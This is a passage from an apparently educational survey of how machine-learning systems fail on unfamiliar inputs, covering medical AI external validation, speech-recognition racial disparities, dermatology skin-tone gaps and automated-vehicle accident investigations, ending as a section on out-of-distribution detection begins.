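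The two readings are less opposed than they look. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun results, and the replication that followed, suggest that an agent trained on varied levels can succeed in situations that no level contained. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of invented games might learn to explore a new one. Each environment would then be new to the model as a particular game but familiar as a small game with hidden rules, so whether the model is handling novelty would depend on which description one uses.

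The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% compares different models on the same test, so it shows that later models are better at ARC-AGI-3 but not what happens to one model when the task becomes less familiar. A test designed like the earlier benchmarks would help to decide between the two readings. Researchers would take a model that already does well, leave it unchanged, and give it environments of a kind that its developers could not have prepared for. A large drop in its score, on tasks that people find no harder, would favour the second reading, while a small drop would favour the first.

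The Foundation did make one comparison with the model held fixed. On the same day in September, it also ran GPT-6 Astra with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the record of earlier steps available to the model, and the score was 99.9%. The model's training was the same in both tests, so missing training data alone can't explain the failures that disappeared. The model could evidently solve those environments if the software kept the right information in its context. Some of the failures in March may have had a similar cause, so even a score near zero is uncertain evidence of what the training data lacked.

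## Field studies of deployed medical and speech systems

When a hospital buys a diagnostic program, the vendor usually keeps the training data. The hospital can still test the program by running it on its own patients and comparing the results with their diagnoses. Testing a finished system on people or sites that did not supply its training data is called external validation. Internal validation uses new patients from the same places as the training data.

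Systems often do worse in external validation. Their training data may have lacked something that matters at the new site, but other differences can lower a model's measured accuracy even when its training data was adequate. The disease may be more or less common there, doctors may define it differently, the recorded diagnoses may contain more errors, or treatment may have changed since the developers collected their data.

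Most medical studies report the area under the curve, or AUC. Pick one patient with the disease and one without it at random. The AUC is the probability that the model gives the higher score to the patient with the disease, so guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. (The curve plots the share of ill patients that a model flags against the share of healthy patients it flags, as the threshold for flagging changes.)

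### An X-ray network that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. The networks copied an existing research model and no hospital used them on patients, but the images came from ordinary care. These are the AUCs on patients held out from training:

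| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each column keeps the test patients the same and changes only the training data. On Mount Sinai's patients, the network trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.107 higher than the one trained at NIH. On NIH's patients, the NIH network scored only 0.033 higher. These gaps are consistent with an effect of missing local data, but differences in how the two hospitals labelled their images may also contribute. The software that read Mount Sinai's reports counted an image as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. A network trained on those labels could learn when Mount Sinai's radiologists tend to mention pneumonia,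 as well as what pneumonia looks like.

The 0.931 in the bottom row is higher than the same network's scores on the two hospitals separately (0.733 and 0.805) because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. If we randomly pair ill and healthy patients from the combined test set, the ill patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH in about 73% of pairs. A program that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using any information about the lungs, gets all of these pairs right. It also gets half of the roughly 25% of pairs from a single hospital right by chance, for a total of about 86%. Zech and colleagues tried such a program, and its AUC was 0.861.

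A network can use this shortcut only if it can detect where an image comes from. A network trained to identify the hospital did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other regions were also enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To measure the effect of the shortcut, the researchers put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied from set to set.

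| Pneumonia rate at NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

No network in this table was trained on images from Indiana. When the two training hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from those hospitals, so the lack of Indiana images in training did no measurable harm. Performance dropped sharply only when the two hospitals' pneumonia rates differed, which made the hospital a patient came from a predictor of the disease.

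The gap in the training data in those cases was a missing combination. In the first row, just 10 of the 10,000 NIH patients had pneumonia, so the network had very few examples of pneumonia in an NIH-style image. Waterbirds on land were also rare in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment. The rise in the middle column is well established, but the fall in Indiana is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence intervals for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

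Testing and using a model at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network also identified, without error, whether portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so the scanner was another possible shortcut. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand.

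### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It kills many hospital patients, and early treatment helps, so hospitals want a warning before it is obvious. Epic Systems, an American maker of patient-record software, sells a model that regularly calculates a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 for each patient. Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of hospitals used it.

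In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) evaluated Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, which had not supplied any training data. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flagged, was therefore 33%, and it missed the other 1,709. Only 183 of the flagged stays involved a patient with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one such patient.

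A higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts and more missed cases. But the AUC is calculated across all thresholds, so Michigan's choice of 6 can't explain the drop to 0.63.

A difference in definitions probably explains much of the gap between the model's claimed and measured accuracy. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team instead used clinical criteria close to those of US health agencies. Singh adds that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but addressed a less useful question. A model developed Epic's way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, which they sometimes fail to do.

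Another external test supports this explanation. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite a validation that tested the same version of the model and identified sepsis from diagnosis codes. The model's AUC was 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. That test took place at a different hospital, so the definition of sepsis may not be the only reason for the better result.

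### One model, several scores

Researchers can separate the effect of the definition from the effect of the training data by scoring the same model's predictions at the same hospital in different ways. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) did this for the original Epic model with 77,582 stays at Michigan. Dutta and colleagues did it for Epic's second version with 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals.

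| Model and hospital | What changes | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan | Counting predictions until discharge / until the patient meets the sepsis criteria / until the first sign of treatment as well | 0.87 / 0.62 / 0.47 |
| Version 2, Mass General Brigham | Definition of sepsis: public health surveillance / clinical research / hospital quality reporting | 0.85 / 0.89 / 0.94 |
| Version 2, Mass General Brigham | Where the patient is: emergency department / ordinary ward / intensive care | 0.90 / 0.82 / 0.76 |

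The training data is the same within each row, so it can't explain the differences there. Some of these differences are larger than the drop from Epic's reported figures to Michigan's 0.63.

The original model's inputs (first row) included orders for antibiotics, fluids and relevant tests, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had placed such an order before the patient met the sepsis criteria. When Kamran and colleagues counted only predictions from before these orders, the model did no better than chance.

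The AUC of 0.47 may make the model look slightly worse than it was, because the researchers used each patient's highest score before the cut-off, and patients without sepsis had longer to reach a high score. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, while patients without sepsis typically stayed for more than three days. The model also had less information early in a stay.

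The last row of the table shows a difference between groups of patients. Very ill patients stand out in emergency departments, which see everything from sprained ankles to organ failure, but they stand out less in intensive care, where nearly everyone has abnormal readings. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a similar pattern across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters, with the original model doing worse where sepsis was more common. A higher rate of sepsis doesn't by itself change the AUC, which compares pairs of patients, one with sepsis and one without, but hospitals with more sepsis tend to have sicker patients overall.

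Missing data could still have contributed. Epic's three source organisations may have had few patients of some kind that Michigan treats often. Testing this would require retraining the original model with Michigan's patients included and scoring it in the same way, which outsiders couldn't do because the model is proprietary.

### A second version, trained locally

Epic released the second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and hospitals can train it further on their own patients' data before using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems.

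| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest and highest site | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, at 60% sensitivity | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so the gap between the developer's figures and outside measurements has largely closed. It also did nearly as well when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90. As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations used the new version, but more than 100 still used the original.

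The new version's improvement may not be due to the local training data, because Epic also changed the type of model and trained it on the same clinical definition of sepsis that the researchers used to score it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 study that they had no version without local training for comparison, because all four sites had trained the model locally.

Each site's model had trained on that site's own patients, yet the AUC was 0.82 at Michigan and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, so a lack of local data probably doesn't explain Michigan's lower result. The researchers point to Michigan's more complex patients, who more often developed sepsis after admission. The score needed to reach 60% sensitivity also varied, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or get too many alerts.

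Michigan's figure also leaves out some of the hardest cases. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour without a blood count. More training data would not supply this missing input.

An alert in use can also change the data used to judge it. The study counts a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders is more likely to be counted as correct. Sepsis rates at the four sites didn't change noticeably after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small. Staff at Mass General Brigham never saw the scores, so the effect couldn't occur there, and the AUC was still 0.89 by the same definition.

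Dutta and colleagues conclude that this result doesn't depend on doctors having already recognised sepsis. Their figures support this for predictions made before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. But the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test that doctors often request when they suspect sepsis.

### Speech recognition for Black and white Americans

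Sepsis has several definitions, but there is usually little doubt about which words a person said. The standard measure for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words the system replaced, left out or added, divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose someone says "he be working late on Fridays" and the transcript reads "he been working late Friday". The system replaced two words and left out one, so the word error rate is 3/6, or 50%.

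Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested five systems on 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers, matching the recordings by age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five systems had a substantial gap. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* reports that the systems got at least half the words wrong in more than 20% of the samples from Black speakers and fewer than 2% of those from white speakers.

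A recogniser for American English is supposed to work for Black Americans, but their speech may still be out-of-distribution, depending on what was in the training recordings. The researchers could not examine the training recordings, but they could narrow down the possible causes of the errors. Many Black Americans speak African American Vernacular English, which has its own grammar and pronunciation. For example, "He be working late" means that he usually works late. A system might fail because it has learned that such word sequences are unlikely, or because it doesn't recognise the sounds.

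Koenecke and colleagues also compared error rates on identical phrases spoken by Black and white speakers. The gap was just as large on these phrases, so it can't come only from differences in grammar or vocabulary. They concluded that the cause was the systems' acoustic models, which connect sounds with words. Koenecke's poster about the study, *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition*, also reports that error rates were higher for speakers who used more features of African American Vernacular English. This makes it less likely that the gap was simply due to poorer recordings.

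This still isn't direct evidence about the training data. According to Stanford Engineering's article, Koenecke speculated that the gap arose because the developers relied heavily on recordings of white Americans. This is plausible, since five systems with different designs had the same weakness. The developers could test it by training one of their systems on more recordings of Black speakers, training a copy on the same number of additional recordings of white speakers, and comparing the two on the original interviews. The published error rates are for the 2020 systems, so they don't show how large the gap is in 2026.

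### Skin disease and skin colour

In *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021) created the Diverse Dermatology Images, a public collection that includes many pictures of dark skin and uncommon diseases, and tested leading skin-disease models on it. The models' AUCs were 29% to 40% lower than in their original tests. A model that started at 0.90 would fall to between 0.64 and 0.54, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Both dark skin and uncommon diseases contributed to the drop.

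Label errors are an unlikely explanation, because a pathologist had confirmed every diagnosis from a tissue sample. But requiring a sample may have made the pictures harder to classify. Doctors usually take one only when a spot looks suspicious, so the collection probably contains few obviously harmless spots. That could explain part of the overall drop. It is a weaker explanation for the difference between light and dark skin, since doctors had taken samples from both groups.

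The best evidence about the cause comes from further training. Daneshjou and colleagues found that training methods designed for robustness did not correct the bias without diverse training data. The 2026 review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the gap between skin tones shrank when the team added suitable images. The models evidently could learn to assess dark skin from more examples, which suggests that the shortage of examples was a cause of the gap.

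However, if the additional dark-skin images come from the same clinics as the test images, the model may also learn about those clinics' cameras and mix of diseases. The clearest comparison would be with a second model given the same number of additional light-skin images from those clinics. If only the dark-skin images close the gap, the improvement comes from the skin tones rather than the clinics.

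The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* describes a model trained mainly on East Asian patients that did poorly on white Americans, whose skin is the best covered in most image collections. This failure is more consistent with a lack of suitable training images than with the idea that dark skin might be harder for any model, for example because redness shows up less clearly on it. But the two groups of patients probably also differed in their diseases and in how doctors photographed them.

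### When the mix of diseases is different

Label shift can also lower a model's accuracy at a new clinic, where some diseases are more common than in the training data. Developers can correct for it without new images. They multiply the model's confidence in each disease by the ratio of its frequency at the new clinic to its frequency in training, then rescale the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose eczema and psoriasis were equally common in training, and a model gives a rash a 60% probability of being eczema and 40% of being psoriasis. At a new clinic, three quarters of these patients have psoriasis. To correct for this, each probability is multiplied by the disease's share of patients at the clinic divided by its share in training. This gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for eczema and 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.60 for psoriasis, or 33% and 67% after rescaling. The answer changes to psoriasis only because psoriasis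 is more common at the clinic than it was in training.

*Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024) applies an adjustment for disease mix to skin images, using 2,500 cases from Stanford Health Care's remote consultations. To the extent that such a correction restores accuracy, the model could already recognise the diseases and was wrong only about how common they were. The correction can't help with a disease the model never learned to recognise.

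*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a 2019 competition in which the best model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies for each diagnosis, fell from 82.0% on familiar kinds of images to 58.8% on a collection closer to everyday practice. Diagnoses that were absent from the training data were particularly difficult. These are missing features in the strict sense, and they can be identified by checking the competition's training images. Image quality and other differences also contributed to the 23-point drop, so it can't be attributed to the missing diagnoses alone.

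### Newer models for skin and X-ray images

The gap between skin tones persists. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis from December 2025, found that the AUC was on average 0.07 lower for darker skin. Models also did best in specialist clinics and worst with smartphone pictures. The difference between skin tones is smaller than the 2021 results might suggest, but it can't establish a trend because the average covers different models, patients and years. The authors attribute the gap to imbalanced training data, but comparing published accuracies can't establish the cause.

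The likely cause remains. According to *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, a July 2026 review, the large public archives that most current models rely on still contain far too few images of dark skin.

Small test sets make progress hard to measure. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, published in January 2026, tested phone apps on 102 pictures from Daneshjou and colleagues' collection. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin of error for accuracy on a set this size is about 13 percentage points, and it is wider for each skin tone separately. Such a test could miss a considerable improvement in an app's accuracy on dark skin.

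Developers train medical foundation models on very large datasets and then adapt them to many tasks, but so far this hasn't removed differences in performance between groups of patients. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review from October 2026, reports that tests on chest X-rays still find these differences, and that they can be larger for people who belong to two disadvantaged groups, such as Black women.

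The cause is harder to identify for X-rays than for skin images. The same review describes label errors and demographic imbalance in the widely used X-ray collections, and either could produce a difference in measured accuracy. If doctors missed a disease more often in Black women, for example, a model that correctly detected it would be marked wrong for disagreeing with their reports. Adding more X-rays of Black women with the same kind of labels would not fix that. A test on cases with independently confirmed diagnoses, like those in the skin collection, would show how much of the difference remains when the labels are correct.

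## Investigations of accidents with automated vehicles

Studies of medical and speech systems cover thousands of cases, but the researchers usually see only the system's inputs and outputs. After a serious accident with an automated vehicle, investigators can learn much more about a single case. The vehicle keeps a timed record of what its sensors detected, how its software classified each object and how the vehicle responded. With this record, investigators can find the step that went wrong, and engineers can sometimes rerun the event with different software.

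Investigators rarely publish anything about the training data. A log can show that the software classified a person as a bicycle, but not how many people with bicycles were in the training images. Official reports are therefore good evidence of how an error happened, but much weaker evidence of whether a gap in the data caused it.

### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph. An employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents to establish their causes and not to assign legal blame, obtained the vehicle's data from Uber. This is the sequence in the NTSB's *Collision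 Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between staying and moving along the left lane |
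| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The radar detected the woman in good time, when she was about 350 feet away. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

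The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. Suppose a person is 4 metres from the car's lane and, a second later, 2.6 metres from it. At that pace she will reach the lane in less than two more seconds. The second position alone doesn't show whether she is moving, and each new classification left the software with only one position. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to predict movement, the goal was wrong, because the software treated vehicles and bicycles in a lane as travelling along it.

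The design also did not account for jaywalking. The system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it might still have predicted that such a person would cross if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian and tracked her movement.

Uber's limits on automatic braking made a late prediction very dangerous. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and could increase the braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within these limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the car could no longer stop before reaching the pedestrian.

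The software then did nothing for one second. Uber had included this delay, called action suppression, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The delay was supposed to give the software time to check the hazard, or the employee time to take over, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began. According to the police, braking could slow the car by about 20 mph per second on that road. After the delay, the software was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually, because it reserved maximum braking for collisions that the car could still avoid. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the woman.

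### The causes the board named

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the employee's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact.

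The board also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators and its failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and its managers rarely checked the videos of operators at work. The other factors the board named were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, probably while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's inadequate supervision of the testing.

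Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the car drove itself, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

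### Learned gaps and design gaps

A learned gap is a kind of input that a model hasn't learned to handle correctly, which can happen when features are missing or underrepresented in the training data. A design gap is a situation for which the system's human-written rules, categories and limits provide no suitable response. Collecting more examples doesn't fix a design gap, because training on more data doesn't change the rules.

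Errors in the trained parts of a system can be separated from errors in its other rules by asking whether the accident would still have happened if every trained part had worked perfectly. In Tempe, a perfect classifier would have recognised a pedestrian from the start. The software would have kept her earlier positions and could have predicted her path from them, so the car would probably have braked in time. But the crash would also have been unlikely if Uber had kept the poor classifier and changed the rule that discarded her earlier positions when her classification changed. The software could then have tracked her steady movement across the road however it classified her. The accident therefore seems to have required both the unstable classification and this rule.

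Uber knew that jaywalkers were a hazard but had not given its software a goal for them. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators said that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. The operators' training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for this.

There is much less evidence that a gap in the training data contributed. A person walking beside a bicycle may be a rare combination in training images, especially at night, and none of the available classes (vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other") clearly fit her. That would explain why the classification kept changing. But she appears in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before the impact, so until then the classifier may have had little data beyond laser measurements of her shape. The NTSB notes that such systems rely on machine learning, but its description of Uber's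 software covers sensors and rules, not training examples, so it doesn't show whether people pushing bicycles were missing from the data.

In a later simulation by Uber, software from September 2018 classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked early enough to avoid her. By then Uber had changed both how the system combined sensor data and how it predicted paths, so the result doesn't show which change was necessary.

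### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly failed to stop. Media reports prompted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

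Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December because the cars had slowed or stopped for school buses and then driven on while the buses' lights were still flashing or their stop arms were still out. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote and filed with NHTSA, the company had programmed the cars to move out of the way when the software calculated that they might be blocking a priority vehicle, a group that includes school buses.

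According to Waymo, this rule had existed for some time without causing the problem. The behaviour appeared only with an August 2025 software version, which changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. With the new method, the software sometimes wrongly classified the car as being in the way. As in Tempe, a mistaken judgement about another road user led to harm because of a written rule.

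Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. After the update, the cars prioritized staying still for a school bus with active signals over getting out of its way. The company also reported other, unspecified improvements. It knew of no collisions and 12 traffic citations related to the fault, all from before the update was complete.

The public record doesn't show whether training data was at fault. If the new prediction method was a trained model, too few examples of buses loading children could have led it to mistake a waiting bus for one trying to leave. But the recall report doesn't describe how the method works or what data it used. The documented repair changed the priority between two actions, which would prevent the behaviour even if the prediction did not improve.

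### Violations after the update

Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 violations by late January 2026, some of them after the recall. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of those nine happened before the August software version, Waymo's explanation can't account for them.

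A later event had a different cause from the one given in the recall report. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes how a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus. This was a form of abstention, because the system handed the decision to a person, who got it wrong. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

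The closest thing to public evidence about data is Waymo's statement that it had met the Austin school district in December to review "data collection of various light patterns and ...", according to Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*. This would fit a gap in what the model learned, such as lamps flashing in a pattern that was rare in the training data, but it would also fit Waymo wanting recordings to test software it had already written.

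In November 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to assess whether a software update was adequate and find out what caused the later school bus incidents. According to the agency's filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

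The later incidents show that the update didn't solve the whole problem, but it may still have reduced the rate of incidents, even though most of them happened after it. The faulty version was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the update was complete. Suppose there were two incidents a week in that period and one a week over the next 30 school weeks. The update would have halved the rate, but 30 of the 48 incidents, more than 60%, would have happened after it.

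### Smoke at a fire scene

Heavy smoke is a better example of a rare scene. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into the scene of a fire that smoke had hidden and that firefighters had not yet closed off with cones. The car braked hard while steering away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Nobody was hurt.

Zoox recalled the software of 105 vehicles because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes. The company states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that this is "the only event of this kind" it has experienced. This links the error to a rare scene more directly than the Tempe or school-bus documents do.

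Even so, a scene that is rare on the road may not be rare in the training data, since developers can simulate smoke or film it on a test track. Zoox writes that the update "enhances existing capability" for detecting smoke, so its engineers had foreseen smoke to some extent. Smoke also hides whatever is behind it, and training can't restore information that never reached the sensors. The car could still have treated the smoke itself as a reason to stop. The report doesn't show whether it failed to do so because a model didn't recognise the smoke or because a rule specified the wrong response, and Zoox left the field for the cause blank.

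### New data, new rules or fewer roads

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a Waymo car that detected potentially impassable flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on. The car had recognized the hazard, so this looks like a gap in the design. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo cars that entered closed sections of freeway, in some cases by driving between the cones. Waymo attributes this to giving priority to other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", so the gap may have been in the design, in what the system had learned, or in both.

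| Case | Restricted operation | New rules or priorities | Better recognition or prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Public testing stopped for nine months, then resumed at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop | Pedestrians may cross anywhere; earlier positions kept; no delay before braking | New way of combining sensor data |
| School buses | None reported | Staying still for the bus comes first | Unspecified improvements |
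| Smoke | Stricter measures to keep away from active fires | Unspecified changes to the response | Better detection of smoke |
| Flooded roads | Limits based on weather and maps | Final repair still in development in May 2026 | None reported |
| Freeway construction | Freeway driving paused | Construction zones get more priority; lower speed when in doubt | Better recognition of the zones |

None of these accounts mentions new training data. Better recognition may well have required some, but engineers can also improve it by changing a threshold or how they combine sensors. The speed of a repair is only weak evidence of whether it involved new data. After a collision in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, Zoox found that its software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" about a car creeping out of a driveway. Three days after the collision, the company had identified the cause and begun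 testing an update, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025). Zoox had little time to collect many new examples on the road, but it could have searched old recordings or generated examples in simulation.

Restricting operation is the quickest repair because the company doesn't need to know the cause. On the day of the incident, Waymo limited driving where floods were likely. This in effect shrinks the operational design domain to exclude conditions the system handles badly. It works for floods, which can be predicted from weather forecasts, and for planned roadworks. It works less well for a fire that started ten minutes ago, which the car would need a run-time monitor to recognise on arrival. Restrictions can also be commercially unattractive. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were running, and a district spokesperson said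 that the company refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

### Why these cases don't add up to a rate

Calculating how often automated vehicles fail in unfamiliar scenes requires knowing how many such scenes they encountered. Investigations start from failures, so they don't provide that number. If a hundred robotaxis had stopped correctly for smoke in the same month, none of those events would have led to a recall report.

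Investigators also don't choose which failures to study at random. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle, and none resembled the Tempe crash, which the NTSB investigated in detail. Austin's count of school-bus violations is high partly because its buses carry cameras that film passing cars. A city without such cameras could have as many violations and record almost none.

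Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that its cars have thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the country and are safer around buses than human drivers. He also said that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year. Waymo's cars committed two dozen in the city, but comparing the totals is misleading because there are far more human drivers. If Waymo's cars had met 2,400 stopped buses in Austin, they illegally passed about 1 in 100, or about 1 in 1,000 if they had met 24,000. Waymo could calculate the actual rate from its logs, but the public reports don't include it.

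Even a complete record of encounters would not help much in estimating incident rates for the rarest scenes. If Zoox published how many fires its cars had passed, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of incidents, based on the single smoke incident, would still run from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the highest rate in that range would be roughly 200 times the lowest.

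## Tests of whether a system can recognise unfamiliar inputs

A robotaxi can be safe in a smoke-filled street without understanding the scene, as long as it recognises that the scene is unlike its training data and stops. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to build this ability into a system. A detector computes a score for every input, and if the score is above a threshold, the system raises an alarm before anyone relies on its answer.

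Most recent detectors are add-ons that read the numbers inside an already trained classifier without changing it. Researchers usually test them on pictures of things outside the classifier's classes, which they sort into near and far OOD. For the recogniser with forty road signs, the toad sign is near OOD because it resembles the deer sign, while a photograph of a sandwich is far OOD.

### How detectors score an input

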